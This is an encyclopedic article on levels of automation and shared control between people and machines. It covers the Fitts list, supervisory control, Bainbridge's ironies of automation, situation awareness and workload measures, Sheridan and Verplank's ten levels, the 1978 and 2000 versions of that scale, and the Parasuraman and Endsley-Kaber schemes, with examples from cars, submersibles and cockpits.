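# Levels of automation and shared control between humans and machines

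## Why the division of work between people and machines needs describing

Levels of automation rank how much of a task a machine does and how much authority the person keeps. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, use them to compare designs for cockpits, control rooms, remotely operated robots and cars. In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time, for instance by both turning one steering wheel. Both ideas exist because most automated machines still need people. Whoever builds one has to decide which parts of the job go to the person, and when the person or the machine can override the other.

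### One car following another

A driver following another car on a motorway sees that the gap has shrunk, decides that it is too short, lifts her foot from the accelerator and sees the gap open again. Engineers call this a control loop, because the result of each action becomes the information for the next. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003; the H stands for horse) describes the control of every conventional vehicle this way. The operator compares what is happening with what ought to be happening, moves the controls to reduce the difference, and watches the surroundings and feels the controls to learn the result. Practice makes much of this automatic, but it still needs the driver's eyes and attention, so in heavy traffic she can read a map only in glances short enough not to interrupt the loop.

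Now she switches on adaptive cruise control. She sets a speed and a gap, a sensor measures the distance to the car ahead, and a computer works the accelerator and brakes to hold the gap. The computer controls the following distance, while she still steers. She also has the new job of choosing the settings, watching whether the system works properly, and braking if it doesn't. Suppose the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary lorry 100 metres away that the system fails to detect. At 30 metres per second, she will reach it in a little over three seconds unless she brakes.

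"Automated" is a poor description of this car, and so is "manual".

### Supervisory control

The driver's new job is called supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors a machine that closes the control loop by itself. The idea comes from work on mechanical arms. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) starts from the "master-slave" arms of nuclear laboratories, where an operator moves one arm and a second arm behind a protective wall copies the motion and passes back any resistance it meets. This works well across a room but badly across space, because a round-trip signal takes 2.6 seconds on average to the Moon and at least 188 seconds to Mars.

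Operators cope with such a delay by making a move blind, waiting for the picture to catch up, and then making the next one. Each move adds one delay, so fifty moves would involve about two minutes of waiting for a job on the Moon and more than two and a half hours for one on Mars. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed making each command cover more. A computer at the far end would pursue a short-range goal using its own sensors, and the operator would supply the goals one after another, adjust the device, and occasionally guide it directly. They added a loop between the operator and a local computer that models the distant arm, so the operator could try out a command without waiting for the delay. Adaptive cruise control has the same structure, though without the delay, because the driver supplies a speed and a gap instead of a stream of pedal movements.

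Ferrell and Sheridan argued for keeping a person involved because people are good at dividing a task into parts. In one example, a pair of jaws has to move block A to a new place without hitting a wall or block B. With ten positions in each direction for the jaws and both blocks, and jaws that open and close, a computer that searches every arrangement has to cover 2 million states. If the supervisor first orders B out of the way and then orders A into place, each search covers only 20,000. A computer today can easily search 2 million states, but each added object still multiplies the number.

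Ferrell and Sheridan also reported an early warning about automating part of a task. S. G. McCandlish, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had simulated an arm that lifted a block from one hole and put it in another. After many hours of practice, the operators could call on automatic routines for parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole. Their aim was to use as few commands as possible. The routines eventually reduced the number, but not at first, because the operators used the help to make the task easier rather than to improve their score, and did worse on the part that remained manual. When the routines had bugs, operators kept calling up the display for reassurance. Ferrell and Sheridan give no figures, so this is an observation more than a measurement, but it shows the driver's situation on a small scale.

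They expected direct control to remain the fastest method when delays are short. But in a later experiment, Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, found an advantage for supervisory control both with a three-second delay and with none. That helps explain how an idea meant for machines on the Moon could spread to machines close to their operators. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) ranks supervisory control among the most influential concepts in the study of people and robots.

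### Listing what each does better

Supervisory control describes how a person and a machine might be connected, but not which tasks each should do. An older method for dividing tasks comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report contains eleven statements about the relative strengths of people and machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them, and a shortened version follows.

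| People do better at | Machines of 1951 do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
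| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list means that a designer should give each function to whichever side performs it better. Holding a steady gap to the car ahead is fast and repetitive, so it goes to the machine. The person gets the job of guessing, from a few hesitant movements, that the driver ahead is lost and about to swerve. De Winter and Dodou defend the list, arguing that real systems turn out roughly this way and that no later, more elaborate method is as simple or as general. They concede that some entries are out of date. By 2011 computers were already reasoning inductively through machine learning and beating people at some kinds of face recognition.

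Outdated entries in Fitts's list could be replaced, but a worse problem is that the comparison seems to lead to an odd result. As the psychologist James Reason put it in 1987, a task that someone can describe exactly should go to a machine, which leaves people with the tasks nobody can describe. Fitts had seen this himself by 1962, when he called his own effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that people do not have fixed strengths. Handing a task to a computer changes the remaining work, and with it what the person is good and bad at. De Winter and Dodou reply, fairly, that such critics never tell an engineer whether to automate a given function, but the objection stands. The list compares a driver who is following a car with a machine doing the same, but once the machine takes over, what matters is how well someone drives after an hour without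 touching the pedals.

The 1951 report was more nuanced than its list, which is what later readers mostly remembered. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down, and it warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their skill. It also distinguished four grades of control, from fully automatic to mainly human, 27 years before Sheridan and Verplank published their ten levels.

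### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned those scattered worries into an argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room keep temperatures, flows and pressures within bounds. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected.

Her argument begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection not chosen to suit people. In practice, the operator must monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, but no longer does the easy parts of the old job, which also provided practice.

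Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. These skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. That operator must then take over when something has usually gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

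Even a skilled person needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but our driver has three seconds to form such a picture.

Leaving the operator only to watch and raise the alarm also causes problems. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A fault can also go unnoticed because the controller compensates for it until it no longer can. And where designers installed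 a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task", because the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Contrary to usual budgeting practice, she concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, simulator practice, and automation that fails obviously instead of gracefully. Where a fault develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. She also saw little sense in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human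 factors* (2025) extends this last point to the whole discipline, which tends to treat human variability as a fault to remove even though few of its own solutions would work without it.

Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, and her brief paper relies on other people's studies, one of them a conference talk. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, not to conditions like a busy motorway. Some of her evidence also favours automation. Ephrath and Young had found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that in a cockpit simulator with many demands, overall control was better with an autopilot. Bainbridge therefore identifies a mechanism but does not show how strong it is, or at which division of work it starts to matter. The mechanism also appeared well beyond process plants. In 2003 Flemisch and colleagues described airline pilots as supervisors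 of their automation who were often quoted as asking "What is it doing now?" and were poorly prepared to notice a problem or step in.

### Measuring what the operator has lost

Researchers call an operator "out of the loop" when they no longer follow a process closely enough to step in well. The most direct test is to make the automation fail in a simulator and measure the operator's return-to-manual performance, meaning how quickly and how well they then do the task by hand. A bad result alone does not show what went wrong. For example, a driver may brake late because she did not notice the lorry, or because she noticed it but was out of practice. Two further measures help distinguish these cases.

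Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The psychologist Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what matters, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. The driver might see the car ahead drift towards the lane marking, understand that it is moving over to avoid an obstacle, and foresee that the obstacle will soon be in front of her. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, report that operators with better situation awareness tend to perform better and make fewer errors, but that there is no single standard way to measure it.

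Asking people to rate their own awareness is easy but flawed, because someone who has missed a lorry does not know it. Endsley's alternative is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions whose answers the simulator has recorded, such as how far away the car ahead was and whether the gap was closing. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* describes a version for air traffic controllers, in which the controller gets an empty map of the sector and marks where every aircraft was. Questions about the future are harder to score, because an experienced observer has to judge what a person with perfect knowledge would have predicted. Endsley's 1995 paper *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* presented two studies in which the interruptions did not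 harm the performance being studied. The method requires a situation that the experimenter can stop, so on a real road researchers have to question the driver while she drives.

Workload is what the task costs the person who does it. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, defines it as the cost to the operator of accomplishing what the mission requires, and counts fatigue and stress among those costs. The questionnaire in her title, which she developed at the American space agency in the 1980s, asks for ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. According to NASA's manual, the person also goes through all fifteen pairs of these six factors and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight *w*, and with ratings *r*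 between 0 and 100 the overall score is

$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Suppose the driver, after an hour behind adaptive cruise control, gives these answers:

| Factor | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 3 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 30 | 3 |
| Effort | 50 | 2 |
| Frustration | 70 | 3 |

Her score is 760/15, or about 51, while a plain average of the six ratings would give 43. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and use the plain average. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) favors the full procedure as more informative, with a reasonable burden on participants. Neither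 version has an agreed threshold above which workload is too high.

A secondary task measures workload without asking people to rate it. For example, a driver presses a button whenever a small light comes on, and the experimenter treats slower or missed responses as a sign that driving leaves her less spare capacity. But the extra task adds to the workload, and people can shift effort between the two tasks, much as McCandlish's operators did when they got their automatic routines.

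Measurements don't consistently show that automation lowers workload and so frees attention for the situation. Hart found studies in which workload and situation awareness rose together, others in which one rose as the other fell, and others in which they were unrelated. Watching for something that rarely happens can also produce very high workload scores because it is so boring.

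## Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate unmanned submersibles, particularly their mechanical arms and sensors. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had proposed supervisory control with Ferrell eleven years earlier. William Verplank had just finished a doctorate under Sheridan. Their 188-page report covers propulsion, programming languages, operators' performance and many other topics, and presents the ten levels in a single table.

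### Why the vehicle had to act partly alone

In 1966 the unmanned submersible CURV raised a lost hydrogen bomb from the seabed off Palomares in Spain, after the crewed submersible Alvin had become entangled at the site. But a vehicle on a cable has to drag the cable, and its weight becomes a serious problem at great depth. Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, considered what would happen if the vehicle had no cable and communicated by sound.

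Sound travels through water at about 1,600 metres per second, so every 1,600 metres of depth adds a second of delay each way. An acoustic link also carries little information. Brooks and Sheridan assumed a rate of 30,000 bits per second, a hundredth of their figure for optical fibre, and estimated that a coarse television picture of 128 by 128 dots would take two seconds to transmit. An operator 1,600 metres above the vehicle would therefore see each complete picture three seconds late. Experiments on arms for use in space had found that delay alone could make a task take four times as long or more, but nobody had yet measured how much more time the slow pictures would add.

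One remedy was to let the vehicle decide more. Verplank proposed another in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, which was to keep the person steering and superimpose a prediction on the slow picture. In simulations, this gave good control under conditions that otherwise made it practically impossible. Designers could therefore divide the work between person and vehicle in several ways, and they needed terms to distinguish them.

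### One decision at ten levels

Suppose a submersible is following a planned course when its sonar detects a rock in the way. A person or a computer has to choose a way around it. The middle column below paraphrases the version of the scale most people now quote, and the right-hand column applies it to this example.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens at the rock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator sees the rock, works out a detour and steers it |
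| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists left, right, over the top and back |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The screen lists left and over the top |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends left, and the operator steers left or doesn't |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The vehicle waits until the operator presses "yes", then goes left |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The vehicle signals "left" and goes after ten seconds unless the operator presses "no" |
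| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The vehicle goes left and reports the detour |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The vehicle goes left, and the operator can look up why the heading changed |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it, the computer, decides to | The vehicle goes left and reports only detours that its program rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The vehicle goes left, or gives up the route, whatever the operator wants |

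The ten levels combine three questions rather than measuring one quantity. Levels 1 to 4 differ mostly in who generates the options, since the person still makes the choice and does the steering. Levels 5 to 7 differ in who chooses and executes. By level 7 the computer does both without asking. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether the person is told afterwards, so the vehicle makes the same turn at the same moment at all three.

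Reporting still matters a good deal, because an operator who never hears about the detours will lose track of where the vehicle is and be less able to help when it gets stuck. But withholding a report increases automation in a different way from taking over a choice, and a designer could vary the two separately. For instance, a vehicle that waits for approval might never report how the manoeuvre went. Some sensible arrangements match none of the ten levels. The operator could mark three acceptable detours on a chart in advance and let the vehicle pick one when it gets there, so that the person generates the options and the computer chooses.

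*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied Sheridan and Verplank's scale to software in which a person and a computer explore data together, and found only five of the ten levels. The highest was the level at which the system acts and then informs the person.

### The wording of 1978 and the wording of 2000

The familiar wording of the ten levels comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The list in the 1978 report, which many people credit as the source, differs in substance at several levels.

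| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person makes all decisions and takes all actions |
| 3 | The computer helps to determine the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
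| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows the person a restricted time for a veto |
| 10 | The computer does the job if it decides that the job should be done, and informs the person if it decides to | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Level 1 is manual control in the later version, but in the 1978 version a computer carries out what the person has decided. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) interprets the lowest levels of the 1978 version the same way. Designing Buildings, an online reference work for the construction trade, still prints the older wording.

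The system that Brooks built at MIT, also called Superman, illustrates what the older level 1 could look like. To teach the arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed its gripper on a nut and pressed a series of buttons to record positions and commands. The arm would grip, make half a turn and pull. If it met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. The operator could then place the gripper on another nut, facing any direction, and run the whole routine with one button. The computer only carried out what the person had decided, using the force on the arm to tell when to stop.

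That is level 1 on the 1978 scale. It has no obvious place on the 2000 scale, because level 1 rules out any help and level 2 already has the computer proposing options. A system at the bottom of the 1978 scale can evidently still take over a lot of work. Brooks and Sheridan found that, even without delays and with a good view, supervisory control could improve on every form of manual control they tested except one, in which the operator moved a master arm and felt the forces on the remote arm.

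Sheridan changed the wording himself. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a version Sheridan published in 1992 that already has the new levels 1 and 10. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, dropped the level at which the computer decides whether to inform the person, leaving nine. Other writers have mixed the versions. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* attributes to Sheridan and Verplank a scale with the later wording at the bottom and something close to the earlier wording at the top. What "level 1" or "level 10" means therefore depends on which list the writer used.

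### Approval and veto

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the machine does when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is on the telephone or the link has failed, a vehicle at level 5 stays where it is because it needs approval, while one at level 6 goes ahead because nobody has vetoed its plan. The screen can look almost identical at both levels, with one proposed detour and one button.

A veto is also only worth something if it can arrive in time. Suppose the submersible starts a clock as it begins to send its proposal along with one picture of the rock. Let *d* be its distance from the ship, *c* the speed of sound in water, *p* the time the picture takes to come through, *r* the time the operator needs to understand the picture and press the button, and *W* the length of the veto window. The proposal has to travel up and the veto has to travel back down, so the veto arrives in time only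 if

$$\frac{2d}{c} + p + r \le W$$

This example uses Brooks and Sheridan's figures of 1,600 metres per second for *c* and two seconds for *p*, and assumes that the window is ten seconds and the operator needs five.

| Depth directly below the ship | Sound travels up and back | Picture | Time left for the operator | The veto arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 m | 2 s | 2 s | 6 s | 9 s |
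| 3,200 m | 4 s | 2 s | 4 s | 11 s |
| 6,100 m | 7.6 s | 2 s | 0.4 s | 14.6 s |

At 1,600 metres the operator can stop the detour with a second to spare. At 3,200 metres the same operator, just as alert, is too late to stop the vehicle from turning. At 6,100 metres, the depth a vehicle must be able to reach to cover 98 per cent of the ocean floor, the operator has less than half a second to look at the rock and decide. The software is unchanged, but in practice the vehicle has moved from level 6 to level 7, where it acts first and the operator learns of it afterwards.

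This vehicle qualifies for level 6 under the 2000 wording, because it allows a "restricted time" for a veto, but not under the 1978 wording, which required plenty of time. The older wording is better here because it makes the level depend on whether a person can actually stop the action. It is also harder to apply, since someone has to find out how long people take. Sheridan notes that some people take much longer than average to understand a situation and act properly, especially under stress, so a window based on the average will be too short for some operators.

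There may not be time for a longer window. If a current is pushing the vehicle toward the rock, waiting for an answer is itself a decision, and perhaps the worst one available. A case like this is the best argument for going beyond level 5. Sheridan accepts a version of this argument for aviation. Where a person has a well-defined time in which to do something and may be overloaded, he thinks the automation had better take control, if only to "buy time". He then asks whether anyone can define such situations well enough, and how long the automation should wait before it steps in. He doesn't give a waiting time, and the scale doesn't include one.

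The traffic alert and collision avoidance system on airliners gives the pilot a similar time limit. When two aircraft are on course to collide, it tells the pilot what to do ("climb, climb, climb"), and the pilot is supposed to start within five seconds. Inagaki places it at level 4 because pilots may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong and because the system cannot move the aircraft. A level 6 system would start the climb itself if the pilot did nothing for five seconds.

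Some writers draw the important boundary lower. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) maps the ten levels onto grades of autonomy and counts levels 1 to 4 as having none, so autonomy begins at level 5. That makes sense if what matters is who carries out the action, but the boundary belongs between levels 5 and 6 if the concern is whether the machine can act without a person's consent.

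### Systems that are hard to grade

Suppose the submersible avoids every rock by itself and reports each detour, but the operator can switch the avoidance off. While it is on, the vehicle is at level 7. The switch does not lower it to level 6, where the person hears about a specific action beforehand and can veto it. The switch turns off all automatic avoidance and can be used at any time, but the operator gets no warning of when to use it. It changes who makes the next decision, which is a kind of authority the scale leaves out, except perhaps at level 10, where a computer that ignores the person would presumably ignore the switch as well.

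Switching off the automation can also be difficult. An operator of Superman could interrupt a running program by pulling on the control arm. By then the computer had moved the remote arm but not the control arm, so the system needed a separate "takeover" state to match their positions again before work could continue. Sheridan says more generally that people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, sometimes much longer than designers expect.

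He discusses the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster but selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft begin to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which can hold an aircraft's speed, into a mode that did not control speed. Neither the two pilots nor the observer with them noticed the change. The aircraft lost height and then speed, and struck the seawall. The pilot had switched off one automatic system and unknowingly lost the help of another, so it would be difficult to assign the cockpit a single level at any point in the sequence.

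The opposite difficulty arises when people always accept a system's recommendations. Suppose the operator has approved all 400 actions the submersible has proposed. Formally, this is level 5, but if she no longer looks at the picture before pressing "yes", the vehicle is in effect acting alone.

The record of approvals can't show which it is. If the computer proposes a bad detour once in a thousand times, independently each time, the chance that all 400 proposals were good is 0.999<sup>400</sup>, or about 67 per cent, so a careful operator would probably have had nothing to reject. Her employer could learn more by slipping some bad proposals into a simulator session and counting how many she rejects. But even a careful operator may not be able to do much if, as Bainbridge argued, people cannot really check a computer that decides faster and better than they do.

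The levels classify systems by what a person is allowed to do, so a system can stay at the same level even if the person's actual influence disappears. Inagaki, for example, puts the collision warnings at level 4 because pilots are allowed to disregard them, no matter how rarely they do.

### What Sheridan wanted the scale for

Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the levels were meant to counter the idea that a system was either automated or not, as people at the time tended to think. Critics complained that the scale did not tell designers how to use it, but according to the book, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to.

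The scale names intermediate levels between manual and automatic control, but an engineer can't use it to choose among them. This limited purpose fits the undersea work. Brooks and Sheridan placed supervisory control between entirely manual and entirely automatic operation, according to how predictable the task was. They quoted Sheridan as saying that engineers automate the predictable parts of a job and count on a human supervisor to deal with the rest.

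In 2000 Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected", but he kept using them as a vocabulary. In *Automation as alien*, written for air traffic controllers and pilots, he said that staying "in the loop" was a matter of debating which level to use rather than a yes-or-no question, and that tools at levels 2 to 5 were beginning to appear at controllers' workstations. A journal later held a debate on whether levels of automation were useful. In his contribution, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan wrote that making a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective", and that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

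His own record is a little less consistent than that. His 2000 paper with Parasuraman and Wickens presented the levels as part of a method for deciding what to automate and how far. Designers using it would choose a level separately for each of four stages of a task, from acquiring information to carrying out an action.

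## Stages, levels and the degree of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's levels are defined by who lists the options, who picks one and who carries it out. But a computer can help a great deal before there are any options to choose from, as Verplank's display did by predicting the vehicle's path. In the 2000 wording of the scale, the display fits neither level 1, where the computer gives no help, nor level 2, where it offers alternatives.

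The 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which gave the ten levels their familiar wording, also addressed this gap. It divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation, based on a simplified account of how people process information.

### Four stages

The submersible that meets a rock can get help at any of the four.

| Stage | A little help | A lot of help |
|---|---|---|
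| Information acquisition: sensing and collecting data | The sonar scans where the operator points it | The computer scans by itself and shows only the echoes it rates as important |
| Information analysis: working out what the data mean | The screen draws the vehicle's predicted path | The screen reports a rock ahead and a collision in 40 seconds |
| Decision and action selection: choosing what to do | The computer lists detours | The computer picks one |
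| Action implementation: doing it | The vehicle holds its depth while the operator steers | The vehicle steers the whole detour |

The ten levels describe the third stage, although from level 5 upward they also cover the fourth, since the computer then carries out what it has proposed. Separating the two stages helps describe systems like the collision warning on airliners, which detects the other aircraft, works out that the two will collide and picks the manoeuvre, but leaves the pilot to fly it. The system is highly automated at the first three stages and manual at the fourth. Inagaki's grade of level 4 is correct, but a system that did no more than suggest a climb once the pilot had spotted the other aircraft would get the same grade.

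Parasuraman and colleagues described a continuum at each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes their model as having ten levels at every stage, but their 2000 paper lists ten levels only for decisions. Much of that list would not suit the other stages. For example, a time limit for a veto makes sense for a detour but very little for collecting sonar data. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey about the fairness of automating parts of a judge's work, instead defines the levels separately for each stage. At the low level of information acquisition, the computer gathers and displays information and offers to filter it. At the full level, it gathers, filters and prioritizes the data without displaying any.

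Rating a whole system with one number can also make research results hard to interpret. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many AI tools automated the entire data analysis and left people only to accept or reject a recommendation. Studies of such tools at level 4 disagreed about whether experts showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without properly weighing other evidence. The survey doesn't explain the disagreement, but one possibility is that "level 4" doesn't specify how much of the underlying analysis the experts could see and check.

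### Choosing the stages and levels

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to guide design, a use Sheridan and Verplank had never intended for their list. The designer picks the stages to automate and a level for each, then checks the likely effects on the system's users. After that, the designer checks how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. If either check changes the design, the designer repeats the process.

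When a patient is admitted to hospital, for example, a pharmacist lists the drugs the patient takes at home, compares the list with the hospital's prescriptions and sorts out the differences. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* maps these three tasks onto the first three stages. Updating the lists and telling the care team could count as the fourth. Suppose a designer's first version automates all four stages to a high degree, so that the software collects the records, finds the discrepancies, decides what to do and changes the prescriptions.

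The first check covers mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Complacency means relying on a system without monitoring it closely enough to notice its mistakes. The pharmacist's workload would fall, but she would no longer read the records, so she would know less about the patient when a doctor rang with a question. She would have little reason to doubt a change the software had made, and after a year she might be slow at doing the job by hand. The designer therefore lowers the level of automation at the third stage, so that the software recommends changes and waits for the pharmacist's approval.

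The second check mainly covers reliability and the consequences of errors, but also how easily the system fits with others. If the hospital admits 200 patients a day with eight drugs each, and the software gets one recommendation in a thousand wrong, it makes 1.6 wrong recommendations a day. If the pharmacists catch nine in ten, one gets through about every six days. The hospital might accept this for vitamin tablets but not for blood thinners, where a wrong dose can kill. So the designer lets the software continue vitamins on its own, but for blood thinners has it show the discrepancy without a recommendation. This changes the pharmacists' workload and the skills they practise, so the designer has to repeat the first check.

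The order of the checks matters because a designer who began with reliability would tend to automate whatever the software does well and leave the pharmacists with the rest. The operators Bainbridge described ended up with an arbitrary collection of tasks in this way.

The 2000 paper offers its model as "an objective basis" for these decisions, which seems too strong. The procedure doesn't specify how much loss of awareness is acceptable for a given drop in workload, or how many errors are too many, so two careful designers could arrive at different systems. They could at least identify the stage and criterion on which they disagreed.

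### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

Endsley and the engineer David Kaber had divided the work differently. Their scheme is best known from Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, but it had already appeared in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, which Kaber and Endsley published in 1997. They wanted levels that would suit piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and remotely operated machines, so they chose four functions common to all of these: monitoring (scanning displays to see what state the system is in), generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each function is assigned to the person, the computer or both. They used ten of the 81 possible combinations.

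| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
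| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In this table, "shared control" refers only to level 4, a narrower meaning than a person and a machine acting on a task together.

The four functions don't match the four stages of the 2000 model. Generating and selecting both belong to its decision stage, and no separate function covers analysis. Verplank's predictive display doesn't fit here either, because no level gives the operator help with monitoring alone.

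Endsley and Kaber's scheme classifies Brooks's nut-removing routine as batch processing, level 3, whereas the routine fell below the lowest level of Sheridan's scale when that scale's wording changed. Sheridan's levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in when the computer reports to the person, would all count as supervisory control in Endsley and Kaber's scheme, provided the person still helps with the monitoring.

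The two scales can rank a pair of systems in opposite orders, as with two submersibles that both steer themselves around obstacles. The first recommends a detour and takes it once the operator approves, but she can also choose another, including one of her own. The second allows only "left" or "over the top" and takes whichever she picks. On Sheridan's scale, the first vehicle is at level 5 and the second is closest to level 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few. On Endsley and Kaber's scale, the first is a blended system at level 6 and the second a rigid one at level 7. Sheridan's order reflects who makes the final choice, while Endsley and Kaber's gives weight to who sets the options. An operator who can see a third route may well feel that the second vehicle leaves her less control.

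Neither order is simply correct, because in Endsley and Kaber's table a higher level can automate one function more and another less. At level 7, for example, the computer does more of the generating but less of the selecting than at level 6. The same kind of trade-off occurs between levels 3 and 4 and between levels 7 and 8. The numbering of these three pairs reflects a judgment about which function matters more. In the other 42 of the 45 possible pairs, the higher level automates every function at least as much as the lower one, and at least one function more.

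The scheme has proved useful for identifying which functions a real machine automates. Mississippi State University's *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* applied it to the MD-11, an airliner with elaborate automatic flight systems. Kaber's team listed the flight control functions, sorted them into monitoring, planning, deciding and acting, and determined whether the pilot or the computer performed each one in each mode. The modes mostly had low levels of automation, and often only helped pilots implement their actions. In a follow-up report with the same title, Kaber (2000) compared the modes that hold a chosen speed, heading or altitude to batch processing. To simulate the highest levels, the team had to assume an additional computer system that would generate and evaluate flight plans and choose the best. A highly automated cockpit could thus leave nearly all the planning to the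 crew. Which functions are automated also matters for performance. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people benefited most from help with implementing actions, so long as nothing failed.

### Ranking systems by degree of automation

To test whether more automation makes people worse at taking over, an experimenter needs to know which of two systems is more automated. Wickens and four colleagues proposed "degree of automation" in 2010 to make this comparison. The degree rises when a system automates a stage at a higher level or includes later stages. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) illustrates this with alarms. An alarm that names the specific problem has a higher degree than a master alarm, which indicates only that something is wrong. Both help with analysis, but at different levels. A system that also advises what to do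 has a higher degree still, because it reaches the decision stage.

Researchers from both groups later spelled the idea out in three postulates. Other things being equal:

1. A higher level of automation is more automation.
2. A later stage of automation is more automation.
3. A combination of higher levels and more stages is therefore also more automation.

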